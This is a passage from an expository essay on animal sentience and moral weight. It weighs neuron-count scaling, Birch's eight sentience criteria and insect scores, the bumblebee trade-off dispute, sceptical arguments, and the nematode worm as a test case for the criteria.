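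Fischer and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis would change few decisions about charity. Under it, a human is worth about 400 chickens, but they cite estimates that, if chicken and human lives had equal weight, campaigns for farmed chickens would do 5,000 to 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. In emulation, though, a factor of 500 between a mouse and a fly could easily change which one to run.

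Fischer and colleagues also argue that anyone who thinks 10,000 neurons in a human brain can be conscious should think it more likely that tiny animals are conscious. This argument applies here because the assumption that raises the mouse's weight also raises the fly's chance of being sentient. They add that someone could just as easily invent the opposite theory, in which small brains suffer most. They suggest treating different types of brain roughly equally until there is better evidence, or at least limiting how much money depends on the hypothesis.

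### Pain in a hand and pain in the whole body

In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) argues that a single subject's experience can be larger or smaller. For example, someone who gains sight in a blind eye sees everything they saw before and more. Trammell thinks the whole field of experience, including sounds and bodily feelings, can vary in size in the same way.

Suppose you put one hand in ice water, then your whole body, and the pain is 4 out of 10 wherever the water touches you. You would rate the intensity the same both times, but the second experience is clearly worse. If we divide the felt body into 50 equal patches, with the hand as one of them, and add up the pain ratings, the total is 4 for the hand and 200 for the whole body.

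Adding is the simplest rule, but others are possible. Trammell allows that two aching arms might be just 1.5 times as bad as one. If every doubling in size made pain 1.5 times as bad, pain in the whole body would be about 10 times as bad as pain in the hand. If the size of the field is proportional to neuron count, pain scales with neuron count raised to the power of 1 under adding and about 0.6 under the second rule.

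Now suppose that a pain of 4 out of 10 covers a fly's whole body. It fills the fly's field just as the ice water filled yours, but Trammell would say it is less bad because the field is smaller. To know how much less, we would have to count the fly's patches in the same units as a human's. Body surface is the wrong unit, because gaining weight doesn't give you more nerves to feel the cold with. Neuron count isn't obviously better. The human cortex devotes far more neurons to the lips than to a similar area of the back, but it's unclear that a burn on the lips is a larger pain. (A mouth ulcer does feel bigger than it looks, so the idea isn't absurd.)

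Trammell's human examples also compare a brain with the same brain after it has lost or gained one source of feeling. The amputee example works only if the brain has not yet adjusted, since the remaining senses may become richer afterwards. A fly's brain differs from a human's in more than the sources of feeling it lacks, so we can't infer the size of its field from these examples.

It's also possible that the sensation of pain spreads across the body while its unpleasantness does not. Fischer and colleagues briefly discuss a similar view, on which experience consists of something like pixels. They reply that only the pixels that feel good or bad would matter for welfare, and they expect these to be few. Trammell answers that when one of two aches stops, we feel better even though the other hurts as much as before. But this would also happen if there were a single overall unpleasantness and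 it had decreased. If unpleasantness works that way, size might add little beyond intensity, and the exponent could be close to 0. Bostrom and Shulman also list the scope of awareness under the quality of an experience, not its quantity.

### Splitting a brain in two

The disagreement is sharpest over split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between these patients' hemispheres to control severe epilepsy. If researchers show half of the word TAXABLE to each hemisphere, the patient may say TAX while the left hand writes ABLE.

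Suppose such a patient contains two subjects, who each feel half of the body, and gets into an ice bath. According to Trammell, Bob Fischer thinks each subject might suffer 99 percent as much as an undivided person, which would make the bath 1.98 times as bad. Trammell thinks each suffers about half as much, for a total of perhaps 0.99. Each subject has roughly half the neurons, so these guesses imply exponents on neuron count of about 0.01 for Fischer and 1.01 for Trammell.

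No measurement can currently settle whether a larger brain holds more experience, and even a divided nervous system may contain only one subject. In its report on counting subjects, Rethink Priorities gives a probability of at most 0.1 that split-brain patients contain more than one subject, and at most 0.025 that an octopus has one subject in its central brain and eight more in its arms.

### Whether experience is super-additive

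Trammell leans towards an exponent above 1, which would make experience super-additive, meaning that a whole brain would hold more of it than the same neurons could in several smaller brains. If a human brain were taken apart and its neurons used to build the brains of smaller and smaller animals, an exponent below 1 would make the total moral weight rise at each step, then drop to zero once only loose neurons were left. Trammell finds this pattern suspicious and thinks it more natural for the total to fall throughout.

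This pattern is not odd, since it also occurs in plants. A gardener can grow ten plants from ten cuttings of one plant, but none from a plant that has been shredded. If a brain needs some minimum number of neurons to feel anything, an exponent below 1 would likewise make total experience rise as the brain is divided into smaller ones, then collapse once the pieces fall below that minimum.

*On Moral Scaling Laws* describes another way super-additivity could arise. If feeling comes from interactions between two kinds of component, and a brain twice as large has twice as many of each, then it has four times as many possible interactions, which gives an exponent of 2. With three kinds of component, the exponent would be 3. But according to the essay, many possible interactions in a large brain would never happen, which would lower the exponent. Here, as with possible pairs of neurons, actual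 synapse counts suggest an exponent only slightly above 1.

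## Scoring animals on evidence of sentience

Every rule for turning neurons into moral weight assumes that the animal feels something. To judge whether it does, researchers look for signs in its nervous system and behaviour. According to *Six-legged suffering* (Ireland, 2025), the UK government asked Jonathan Birch in 2020 to lead a study of which animals to treat as sentient. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) set out eight criteria and applied them to cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives).

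The list updates one that Smith and Boyd wrote for vertebrates in 1991, which required particular structures, such as opioid receptors. Birch's team accepts any structure that does the same job, so an invertebrate doesn't lose points just for having a brain unlike ours.

### The eight criteria

Criteria 1 to 4 concern whether the nervous system could support sentience, and criteria 5 to 8 whether the animal behaves in ways that feelings would help to explain.

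1. Nociceptors: the animal has nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli. Pain from an injury normally starts with these cells.
2. Integrative brain regions: parts of the brain combine information from different senses. In humans and other mammals, sentience seems to depend on such regions.
3. Integrated nociception: nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions, so a harmful stimulus can do more than trigger a local reflex.
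4. Analgesia: painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs, antidepressants or the animal's own chemicals change how it responds to harm, in the way we would expect if they eased pain.
5. Motivational trade-offs: the animal weighs a harm against a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares the two on a common scale. In humans, pleasure and pain plausibly provide that scale.
6. Flexible self-protection: the animal tends, guards or rubs a wound, which suggests that its brain represents where the injury is.
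7. Associative learning: the animal links a harmful stimulus to a neutral one, or learns a new way to avoid harm. Simple conditioning isn't enough, because people can do it unconsciously. Better evidence comes from learning across a time gap, or relearning after the safe and harmful signals swap.
8. Analgesia preference: when injured, the animal seeks out a painkiller, prefers a place where it received one, or chooses one over food. This would suggest that it wants the pain to stop.

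*Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an update of the 2021 review by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, explains that no single criterion proves sentience. It leaves stress hormones off the list because pain and physiological stress can each occur without the other.

### From confidence levels to "strong evidence"

For each criterion, reviewers read the available studies and decide how confident they can be that the animal meets or fails it. Very high confidence means there is no room for reasonable doubt. High confidence means the evidence is good and clearly outweighs any contrary evidence. Confidence is medium if the studies are unreliable, few or conflicting, and low if there is little evidence or it is badly flawed.

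An animal scores one point for each criterion it meets, if confidence in the finding is high or very high. Three or four points count as "substantial evidence" of sentience, and five or six as "strong evidence". Schnell and colleagues describe seven as "very strong". If an animal scores no points, its sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that it lacks the features the criteria describe.

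Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) stress in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that the label "strong evidence" means enough evidence for animal welfare law to treat the animal as sentient. It doesn't mean that the probability of sentience is above 50 percent or any other figure.

They also describe cases that are awkward for the criteria. An unconscious person still has nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between them, and still responds to painkillers, which would earn four points. Rats with the upper part of the brain removed or disconnected still protect their wounds flexibly, and cats in the same condition still learn simple associations. The unconscious person is less of a problem, because the neural criteria concern the kind of nervous system an animal has, and a human nervous system normally does produce pain. The rats and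 cats are harder to explain because they lack the brain regions that most researchers think feeling requires.

Giving each criterion equal weight also counts some evidence more than once. An animal can't have pathways from its nociceptors to its integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any animal that meets criterion 3 automatically gets three points.

Fischer and colleagues suggest weighting the criteria instead. For example, analgesia preference might be worth two points and associative learning one. Weak evidence would get 25 percent of a criterion's points, and robust evidence would get all of them. They accept that the exact numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the method would let people check whether a disagreement about the weights changes any decision.

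### The scores

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the criteria to six orders of insects, drawing on over 300 studies. The table gives the scores for adult insects, with those of crabs and octopuses for comparison. Each neuron count is for a single species or type of animal in the group, and a dash marks groups without a commonly cited count.

| Adult animals | Neurons | Criteria met | Evidence |
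|---|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 140,000 (fruit fly, brain) | 6 | Strong |
| Cockroaches and termites | about 1 million (cockroach, brain) | 6 | Strong |
| Bees, wasps, ants and sawflies | 960,000 (honeybee, brain) | 4 | Substantial |
| Butterflies and moths | – | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | – | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Beetles | – | fewer than 3 | Less than substantial |
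| Crabs | perhaps 100,000 (lobster) | 5 | Strong |
| Octopuses | several hundred million (whole nervous system) | 6 or 7 | Strong or very strong |

Flies and cockroaches both meet the four neural criteria and the associative learning criterion. Flies get their sixth point for motivational trade-offs, and cockroaches get theirs for flexible self-protection.

The octopus has two scores because Schnell and colleagues credit it with meeting seven criteria in their abstract and six in their discussion. Six fits their detailed judgements better, because they have only medium confidence that octopuses prefer painkillers when injured and found too little evidence to decide whether octopuses make motivational trade-offs. They credit cuttlefish and squid with meeting four criteria each, and nautiluses with meeting one.

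The scores don't follow neuron count. Flies score higher than bees, although a honeybee has about seven times as many neurons as a fruit fly. An octopus has thousands of times as many neurons as a fly, but if its score is six, the two have the same score.

### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

The best-known result for bees comes from an experiment in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022). Bumblebees chose between feeders of two colours, one always marking a 40 percent sugar solution and the other a solution of between 10 and 40 percent, depending on the trial. Sometimes all the feeders were cool, and sometimes the researchers heated the feeders that always held 40 percent sugar to 55 °C, which bees normally avoid.

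When feeders of both colours held the same sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the sugar in the cool feeders got weaker, the bees fed from the hot ones more often. They had to choose by colour before tasting anything, so they were relying on their memory of each feeder.

In a separate memory test, the feeders held only water. The bees still avoided the colour that had marked the hot feeders if both colours had offered equally sweet rewards, but preferred it if it had marked the sweeter ones. None of the feeders was hot during this test, so a reflex response to heat can't explain these choices.

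The original experiment used 41 bees, but the researchers excluded nine that had shown no clear preference for the sweeter feeders even when no feeder was heated. In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University reanalysed the data and found no support for the original conclusions. With a simpler statistical model, the bees' response to heat no longer depended on how much sugar was on offer.

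Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026) replied in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* that their own model fits the data much better because it allows some bees to react more strongly to heat than others. In that model the key result has a *P* value of 0.033, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this strong about 3 percent of the time. With all 41 bees included, the value is 0.037. Read and Nityananda (2026) still disagreed in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*.

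The bees seem to differ a lot in how they react to heat, which favours the more complex model. But a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 is fragile if it disappears under another model. A new experiment with more bees would help more than another reanalysis. A broader worry is that much simpler animals, such as nematode worms, also make trade-offs. If bees no longer met this criterion, they would still meet at least three others, which is still "substantial evidence".

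### Wounded antennae and rolling balls

Rowe reports in *Research Summary* that when researchers touched a bumblebee's antenna with a heated probe, the bee groomed that antenna. A merely agitated bee would have had no reason to single out the burned antenna, so the grooming suggests that the bee registered where the injury was. The experiment tested entomologists' long-held belief that insects ignore their injuries. It appeared in 2024, too late for the 2022 review, so it could raise the bees' score.

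Bumblebees also roll small balls. In a 2022 study by Galpayage Dona and colleagues, 45 bees could walk straight to their food or turn aside into an area with wooden balls. Some rolled balls repeatedly for no reward, one of them 117 times. Many people take this as evidence that bees play and enjoy it, but Ireland points out that nobody knows why the bees do it or how they feel while doing it. Ball rolling doesn't raise the bees' score, because all eight criteria concern pain.

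### Fruit flies

Fruit flies score points for several behaviours. Rowe describes an experiment in which flies crossed an electrified barrier to reach a reward and tolerated a higher voltage for ethanol than for sugar. Flies also learned to avoid shapes that researchers had paired with heat, despite distractions during training.

Some drugs also have similar effects in flies and vertebrates. Fruit flies given γ-oryzanol, which reduces anxiety in vertebrates, avoid light less. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) say this isn't direct evidence of pain but may indicate some form of experience. 80,000 Hours' *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs* describes similar work in which human antidepressants relieved depression-like states in flies.

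In 2019, Khuong and colleagues removed one leg from each of a group of fruit flies and let the wounds heal. Afterwards, the flies tried to escape from a surface at 38 °C, which uninjured flies tolerated. People with nerve damage often develop a similar sensitivity, which is painful. But Khuong's team traced the change in the flies to a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, outside the brain, and a change there could make a fly quicker to escape from heat without making it feel anything.

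### Do injured animals seek painkillers?

Criterion 8 may provide the best evidence, because it's hard to see why an animal without feelings would seek out a drug that only dulls pain. Ireland notes that no study has conclusively shown injured insects doing this. Fruit flies will take ethanol and bees will take nicotine, but the insects in those experiments were healthy.

In the one direct test on insects, injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues give two reasons not to count this as a failure. Insects have no opioid receptors, so morphine may not relieve their pain. The experimenters also offered morphine and ordinary food at the same time, which would have made it hard for any animal to tell which one later made it feel better.

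Crook (2021) let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some of them with dilute acetic acid and shut them in the chamber they had preferred. The injected octopuses picked at the injection site with their beaks, stripping away skin, and later avoided that chamber. Those that then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the other chamber came to prefer that one. Neither saline injections nor lidocaine without the acid changed which chamber the animals preferred.

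Each group had only seven or eight octopuses, and Schnell and colleagues point out that Crook didn't include a group that received acid and then saline, instead of lidocaine, in the second chamber. Without that group, Crook couldn't rule out that the octopuses moved to the second chamber mainly to avoid the first, rather than because of the lidocaine. This is why Schnell and colleagues have only medium confidence that octopuses meet the criterion.

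### Unmet criteria are mostly untested ones

Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect fails any of the eight criteria. Flies' lead over bees therefore reflects the larger amount of good evidence about flies. Laboratories breed fruit flies in their billions, so researchers have had far more chances to find nociceptors, trace pathways and test drugs. Beetles have the lowest score of the six orders, but Crump and colleagues say researchers have barely investigated them.

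The scores also depend on how widely the reviewers group animals. The reviewers score whole orders, but most of the data on each order come from one or two species. In the order that includes bees, wasps and ants, most of the evidence is about fairly large social species, while most species are tiny solitary wasps that lay their eggs in other insects. Grouping more widely raises the score. Fischer and colleagues calculate that insects as a class would meet seven criteria, although none of the six orders meets more than six.

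Fleas and scorpionflies, the closest relatives of flies, would get no point for criterion 1 because nobody has looked for nociceptors in them. But every insect studied so far has genes for the channels that nociceptors use to detect harm. Fischer and colleagues think reviewers should treat this as some evidence that fleas have nociceptors.

The original format made it easy to confuse a lack of research with a lack of ability. In an online post summarising the insect review, Barrett, Chittka and colleagues used green for high confidence and white or red for low. Barrett explained in the comments that green meant confidence in the verdict, whether positive or negative. If there were excellent studies of pain in rocks, a rock would get eight green boxes and a score of zero. The lowest confidence level covered both very poor evidence and no evidence. A later version of the table in Barrett (2023),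 published in *Insect Sentience*, uses hatching to mark criteria with no research.

Someone comparing animals can avoid the confusion by giving each criterion one of four marks:

| Mark | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Good evidence shows that the animal has the feature | Octopuses tending wounds |
| Failed | Good evidence shows that it lacks the feature | Nociceptors in sponges, which have no neurons |
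| Unclear | Researchers have looked, but the evidence is weak or conflicting | Octopuses and honeybees seeking painkillers |
| Untested | Nobody has looked | Squid seeking painkillers |

We can then report a range instead of a single score. A fly has met six of the eight criteria and failed none, so its final score could be anywhere from six to eight. A bee's could be from four to eight, and a nautilus's from one to eight. A sponge fails at least the first three criteria, so it can't score more than five. The ranges for flies and bees overlap, so the present scores give us little reason to think that flies are more likely to be sentient than bees, but they give us a better reason to reject the idea that a fly has too few neurons to show any evidence of sentience.

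### The case against insect pain

The biologist Shelley Adamo thinks insects probably don't feel pain. Adamo's *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019) starts from studies of people with electrodes in their brains. Researchers gave them painful laser pulses and asked them to move as soon as they felt pain. Some regions that process harmful stimuli, including the insula and the amygdala, became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement, which suggests activity there isn't enough for pain. The feeling seems to come slightly later, when a wider network combines the sensation with emotion and memory.

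Adamo finds little sign of such a network in insects. Information about harm reaches two complex parts of the insect brain, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, but they appear to process it separately. The two have no direct connections to each other, and both have few neurons that send signals out. A honeybee's mushroom bodies can have 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred output neurons. Adamo considers this lack of connections more important than the small number of neurons.

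She accepts that insects could have a more modest kind of pain with a simpler circuit, but argues that even this would use significant energy. A lobster uses about 30 neurons just to control two rhythms in its gut, so pain would presumably need more than that. If it needed 100 extra neurons, a fly's brain would use 0.1 percent more energy, leaving less for things like reproduction. Such a circuit would evolve only if pain did something useful that a circuit using less energy couldn't do.

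Adamo doubts that the behaviours used to score animals indicate sentience, because robots can show many of them too. Engineers have built a robotic rat that gets a "discomfort" signal when wet and learns to solve a water maze, as real rats do. Another robot accepted low-quality food when it was safe but refused it near an artificial predator, much as honeybees become pickier after being shaken. A cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons can also show something like learned helplessness, which in dogs serves as a model of depression. Adamo thinks it more likely that this can happen without any feeling than that 1,000 neurons can be depressed.

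### Replies to the sceptics

The claim about missing connections has weakened since 2019. Ireland reports that maps of the fruit fly's brain have since shown connections between regions that process harmful stimuli. Adamo had already noted that indirect connections existed and that better maps might reveal more integration. She also warned that if we use the human brain as the standard, every other kind of brain will seem to fall short.

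The argument that pain would take up too many of an insect's neurons depends on whether pain is useful. Most of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain serve vision, so the brain could surely include another hundred for pain if pain helped the fly to survive. The robots show that behaviour alone can't settle whether an animal feels pain, which is why half of the eight criteria concern the nervous system. They don't show that pain is useless, because if a robotic rat were a good reason to doubt that insects feel pain, it would be an even better reason to doubt that rats do.

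In a 2025 article that Rowe summarises, the biologist Meghan Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer reply to a sceptical paper by Eisemann and colleagues (1984). They argue that a small brain is a poor reason to rule out pain. A tarantula hawk wasp has about 1.8 million neurons, the same as the Algerian sand gecko, which has the smallest known brain of any vertebrate. So anyone who thinks the gecko can feel pain can't dismiss the wasp for having too few neurons. The argument is weaker for the fruit fly, which has less than a tenth as many neurons.

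Eisemann and colleagues also described insects that kept behaving normally after severe injuries, and Adamo adds cockroaches and crickets that eat their own internal organs. Barrett and Fischer reply that such stories are striking partly because they are rare. In one study, only 0.63 percent of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat from their own wounds. An insect with an injured leg may also not need to limp, because it has an outer skeleton and five other legs. Injured people, such as soldiers in battle, sometimes carry on too, and we don't conclude that they can't feel pain.

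Barrett and Fischer claim only that whether insects feel pain is an open question. A better test might come from masking, which means showing people something without their being aware of it. According to Ireland, Birch suggests finding out which abilities people lose when a stimulus is masked, then checking whether animals lose the same abilities together. Such a pattern would be much harder to dismiss than a single behaviour that an engineer could program into a robot.

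### From evidence to law

Birch and colleagues recommended that UK law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. The government extended its bill to both groups, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 now covers them. The Act doesn't cover insects, although adult flies meet more criteria than crabs do. Neuron counts don't explain the difference, since Ireland says a lobster may have as few as 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly. Timing is the likelier explanation, because the government's report covered only cephalopods and decapods, and Birch joined the team that reviewed the evidence on insects after the legislation had left insects out.

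Fischer and colleagues use the example of birds to defend five criteria as enough to justify legal protection. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, apart from those used in research and farming. By the researchers' count, birds would have met only three criteria on the evidence available in 1969. They argue that if protecting birds was right, we should be willing to take precautions for insects that meet six.

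One could object that people already had other reasons to think birds were sentient, so they needed less evidence. Fischer and colleagues answer that it was much more common at the time to see birds as automata. That may be true, but the objection stands, because we are judging the decision now and can count what we have since learned about birds. The comparison supports caution better than it supports the claim that flies are sentient, and a person can be cautious without accepting that claim. Adamo, for example, thinks insect pain is unlikely but takes precautions with the insects in her own laboratory.

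## Checking the criteria against the nematode worm

A list of signs of sentience is useful only if animals that feel nothing tend to fail it. No animal is known for certain to feel nothing, but the usual candidate is *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, all of which researchers have mapped. Yet Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, count it as meeting five of the eight criteria, as many as crabs meet and one more than bees. Birch's team classes five as "strong evidence" of sentience.

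### The worm's score, criterion by criterion

The worm has nociceptors. The best known are a pair of neurons called ASH, which respond to copper, glycerol and the smell of octanol, according to *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Researchers disagree about whether the worm has an integrative brain region. The closest thing it has to a brain, a ring of nerve fibres around the throat and the clusters of cells beside it, contains about 180 neurons. Zalucki and colleagues accept this as integrative because its interneurons, which lie between the sensory and motor neurons, receive signals from several senses. Barrett reports that the philosopher Irvine, in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience* (2022), judged that the worm fails this criterion. Barrett adds that, because the worm's nervous system has been completely mapped, we can treat this as evidence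 that it has no such region. They all have the same map, so they must disagree about how much integration is enough.

Oddly, Zalucki and colleagues don't credit the worm with pathways from its nociceptors to an integrative region, although they describe such a pathway. If the nerve ring satisfies criterion 2, the worm should arguably get this point too, which would give it six, the same as the fruit fly.

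Painkillers affect the worm much as they affect us. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, cites an experiment in which morphine made worms less inclined to avoid dangerous heat. The worm's own opioids also dampen its response to harm when food is present. Irvine thinks these findings show very little, because animals with nociceptors always seem to have some internal way of dampening them. A drug that acts on that system would change the animal's behaviour whether or not it felt pain.

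Worms also learn. After researchers paired an odour with harmful acid, worms avoided the odour for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives two or three weeks. However, this looks like the simple conditioning that Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, proposed excluding from criterion 7.

Zalucki and colleagues don't credit the worm with tending its wounds or seeking painkillers. Irvine knew of no experiment that had offered injured worms a painkiller, so criterion 8 is untested.

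### Crossing a barrier to reach food

The fifth point is for motivational trade-offs, for which the evidence is unusually detailed. In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a barrier of concentrated glycerol between worms and diacetyl, a chemical that smells of food. The glycerol can kill a worm by drawing water out of its body. Worms that had fasted for six hours were more likely to cross than well-fed worms. But if they had eaten a harmful gut bacterium before fasting, they crossed no more often than well-fed worms. The infection didn't change how they responded to the odour or the glycerol alone, so it seems to have changed how they balanced the two.

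The team then worked out how this happens. ASH detects the glycerol, and a pair of neurons called AWA detects the diacetyl. Fasting causes a third pair, ADF, to make a diacetyl receptor, so ADF begins to detect the food's odor too. ADF then releases a moderate amount of serotonin, which makes the worm more likely to cross. Infection causes ADF to make more of the receptor and release more serotonin, which acts on different interneurons and keeps the worm where it is.

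Researchers could reverse the worm's apparent decision by changing the amount of one receptor in two cells. In fasted worms that lacked the receptor, restoring a little of it returned crossing to normal, while adding a lot made the worms stay put as if they were infected.

Zalucki and colleagues combined earlier experiments to trace a different trade-off. Well-fed worms quickly back away from octanol, then move forward again to continue feeding. Hungry worms take longer to stop, as if tolerating the smell in the hope of finding food. Worms without the neuron ASH ignore dilute octanol. AIB, an interneuron, combines signals from ASH with signals from AWC, a neuron that responds to food odours. When researchers destroyed AIB, hungry worms stopped as quickly as well-fed ones. Two more types of interneuron, RIM and AVA, pass the combined signal on towards the muscles.

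Zalucki and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call these five types of neuron both necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the octanol response by manipulating RIM or AVA alone, and that worms without RIM can still make long reversals. But nothing suggests that the full circuit is much more complicated. The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs goes further and argues that the worm's choice between hunger and drying out comes down to a single inhibitory synapse.

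### Three conclusions from the same worm

Irvine assumes that the worm feels nothing and uses it to test a list of 14 signs of pain that other researchers had compiled. If the worm shows a sign, that sign can't distinguish pain from nociception. Irvine accepts only one of the 14, learning to avoid a particular place, without qualification. Several others might be valid if made more demanding.

Zalucki and colleagues instead suppose that the worm is sentient and identify the circuit described above as the one that would have to produce its feelings. Its layers of interneurons resemble those in the mammalian spinal cord, the retina and the first visual area of the cortex. In humans, none of these is enough to produce an experience without further processing elsewhere. They conclude that the worm's circuit probably isn't enough either, and that trade-offs are not sufficient evidence of sentience.

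Others treat these signs as possible evidence of consciousness. *The Conscious Nematode*, a 2023 review, describes the worm's abilities as hallmarks of a minimal form of consciousness. *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?* (2022), by the philosopher Kristin Andrews, also raises the possibility that the worm is conscious. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, Andrews later found "substantial evidence" of sentience in the worm and suggested building a theory of consciousness on the assumption that all animals are conscious. Crump and colleagues reply that we should stay open to this possibility, but that assuming it would not be open-minded.

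### How neuron count returns as a premise

Irvine tests how often the criteria give false alarms by applying them to the nematode worm, on the assumption that it cannot suffer, much as doctors try a medical test on people they know to be healthy. But nobody knows that the worm cannot suffer. Irvine admits that the assumption may "simply be question begging" and defends it on the grounds that the worm has only 302 neurons and arguably little centralised processing.

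The first reason is a problem for comparing a ranking based on evidence with one based on brain size. If we discard a sign because a very small nervous system shows it, we have used size to choose the evidence. Small-brained animals will then score lower partly because we assumed that one of them feels nothing.

Assuming that the worm is not sentient can greatly change our estimates for other animals. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that flies are sentient, and we think 90 percent of sentient animals make trade-offs but only 10 percent of non-sentient ones do. Seeing a fly make a trade-off raises the chance to 69 percent. But if we assume the worm is not sentient, its trade-offs might lead us to think that half of non-sentient animals make them. The same observation of the fly then raises the chance only to 31 percent. In this invented example, the assumption about the worm more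 than halves our estimate for the fly without any new evidence about flies.

We can avoid the circularity for some criteria by using a different test case. Irvine cites experiments in which rats learned to avoid harm using only the spinal cord. A rat's spinal cord has far more neurons than a worm, yet most researchers think it feels nothing by itself. This is a good reason, unrelated to neuron count, to distrust simple avoidance learning as a criterion. Dawkins, in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, argues that simple machines could meet all eight criteria. Machines are a less useful test case, because they can only imitate nociceptors or a response to morphine.

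The case against using trade-offs as a criterion depends heavily on the worm, because no other evidence against it is as good. Crump and colleagues found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, and it isn't clear that anyone has looked.

### Is there another reason to exclude the worm?

Irvine's second reason, the lack of centralised processing, doesn't depend on neuron count. It concerns how the nervous system is organised, so it could also apply to a worm with a million neurons. The worm's wiring gives this reason some support, since far fewer of the worm's neurons than of the fly's have all their connections within the brain. But this is a difference of degree, and no one has shown how much integration is needed for feeling.

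Another possible reason to exclude the worm is that it may have no map of its surroundings. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that experience requires an internal model of the body in space, which they think insects have and worms lack. Goldfish remember for at least a day where in a tank they received shocks, but a worm that has learned to avoid an odour can do so by moving to where the odour is weaker, without knowing where anything is. However, Zalucki and colleagues point to a 2021 experiment in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze and still took the correct route after the food cues had gone. They take this to mean that worms use sensory maps and should count as conscious by Barron and Klein's standard. A worm might also solve the maze by learning which way to turn, so the experiment only weakens this reason for excluding it.

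The simplicity of the octanol circuit is a third reason. It means that feeling isn't needed to explain that one behaviour, but it doesn't show that the rest of the worm feels nothing. The comparison with the spinal cord and retina is also very broad, because many circuits have sensory cells, layers of interneurons and an output, perhaps including some that contribute to experience. Zalucki and colleagues also rely on evidence that human experience depends on the cortex. If other animals needed a cortex too, the argument would exclude flies, crabs and fish along with worms, so it couldn't help to tell them apart.

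Crump and colleagues add that every feeling must have some neural mechanism, so finding the mechanism doesn't rule out the feeling, though they accept that a very simple mechanism would weaken the case. Brembs worries that as researchers trace more circuits, they could explain away every behavioural sign of feeling, perhaps including our own. In courting male flies, for example, rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a fly that carries on despite danger may not be weighing anything up.

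### Which trade-offs count

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, respond by refining the criterion. They first set aside trade-offs that evolution has made in advance. For example, some parasitic wasps follow a fixed rule for when to leave a patch of hosts, based on how many hosts they have met. This behaviour balances benefits and drawbacks without the wasp having to weigh them.

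Balancing competing motives by degrees isn't enough either. In one experiment, thirsty rats drank more as the drink got sweeter and the tunnel leading to it got warmer, and researchers could predict how much they would drink at new combinations of the two. Michel Cabanac, who helped run the experiment, thought that pleasure and discomfort gave the rats a common currency for such choices. But worms also cross a copper or fructose barrier more readily when the food odour is stronger or the barrier weaker.

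Brown and Birch give most weight to trade-offs with these features:

- The animal connects good and bad to a representation of things in the world, such as a particular feeder or shell.
- It combines information from several senses or from different times.
- The trade-off interacts with attention and memory.
- A fast, centralised process takes over from slower or more local ones, and does so more strongly as the harm gets worse.

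Bumblebees choose between feeders by remembering what each colour meant. Hermit crabs use sight, touch and memory to judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour. It takes a stronger shock to drive them out of a good shell than a poor one. Later researchers suspected that the wires had delivered stronger shocks in the poor shells, so they repeated the test with one type of shell and found that crabs were less likely to leave when they could smell a predator. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs seen in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that matter, while those seen in worms have none.

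They base this on the worm's circuitry. Some of the worm's choices need only two sensory neurons and one interneuron, which adds up the signals for and against moving forward. Nothing in the circuit seems to represent food as distinct from the smell of food. They say the number of neurons is "not decisive", since a single neuron can contain complicated machinery, but that in this case a very simple diagram explains the behaviour. This is a better argument than Irvine's appeal to 302 neurons because it would apply equally to a simple circuit inside a large brain.

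The verdict of "none" may be too harsh. The worm in the glycerol experiment takes account of a threat, an odour, hours of hunger and an infection in its gut. Brown and Birch already knew that hunger and infection affect worms' choices, and argue that such factors merely adjust the circuit mechanically and don't contribute to a representation of the worm's own condition. But everything in a brain is mechanical at some level, and they don't give a precise test for when an adjustment becomes a representation.

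Even a sophisticated trade-off might not involve feeling. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce such a trade-off, three of which don't require sentience. For example, an animal could learn habits from an unconscious reward signal. Severe pain can also make careful choices harder, because it takes over our attention. Brown and Birch suggest looking for such effects directly. If present pain takes up more attention than remembered pain, bees might demand more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose a hot feeder from memory.

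### Grading the criteria and setting a minimum size

A scorer can use the worm to separate weak and strong forms of the same sign:

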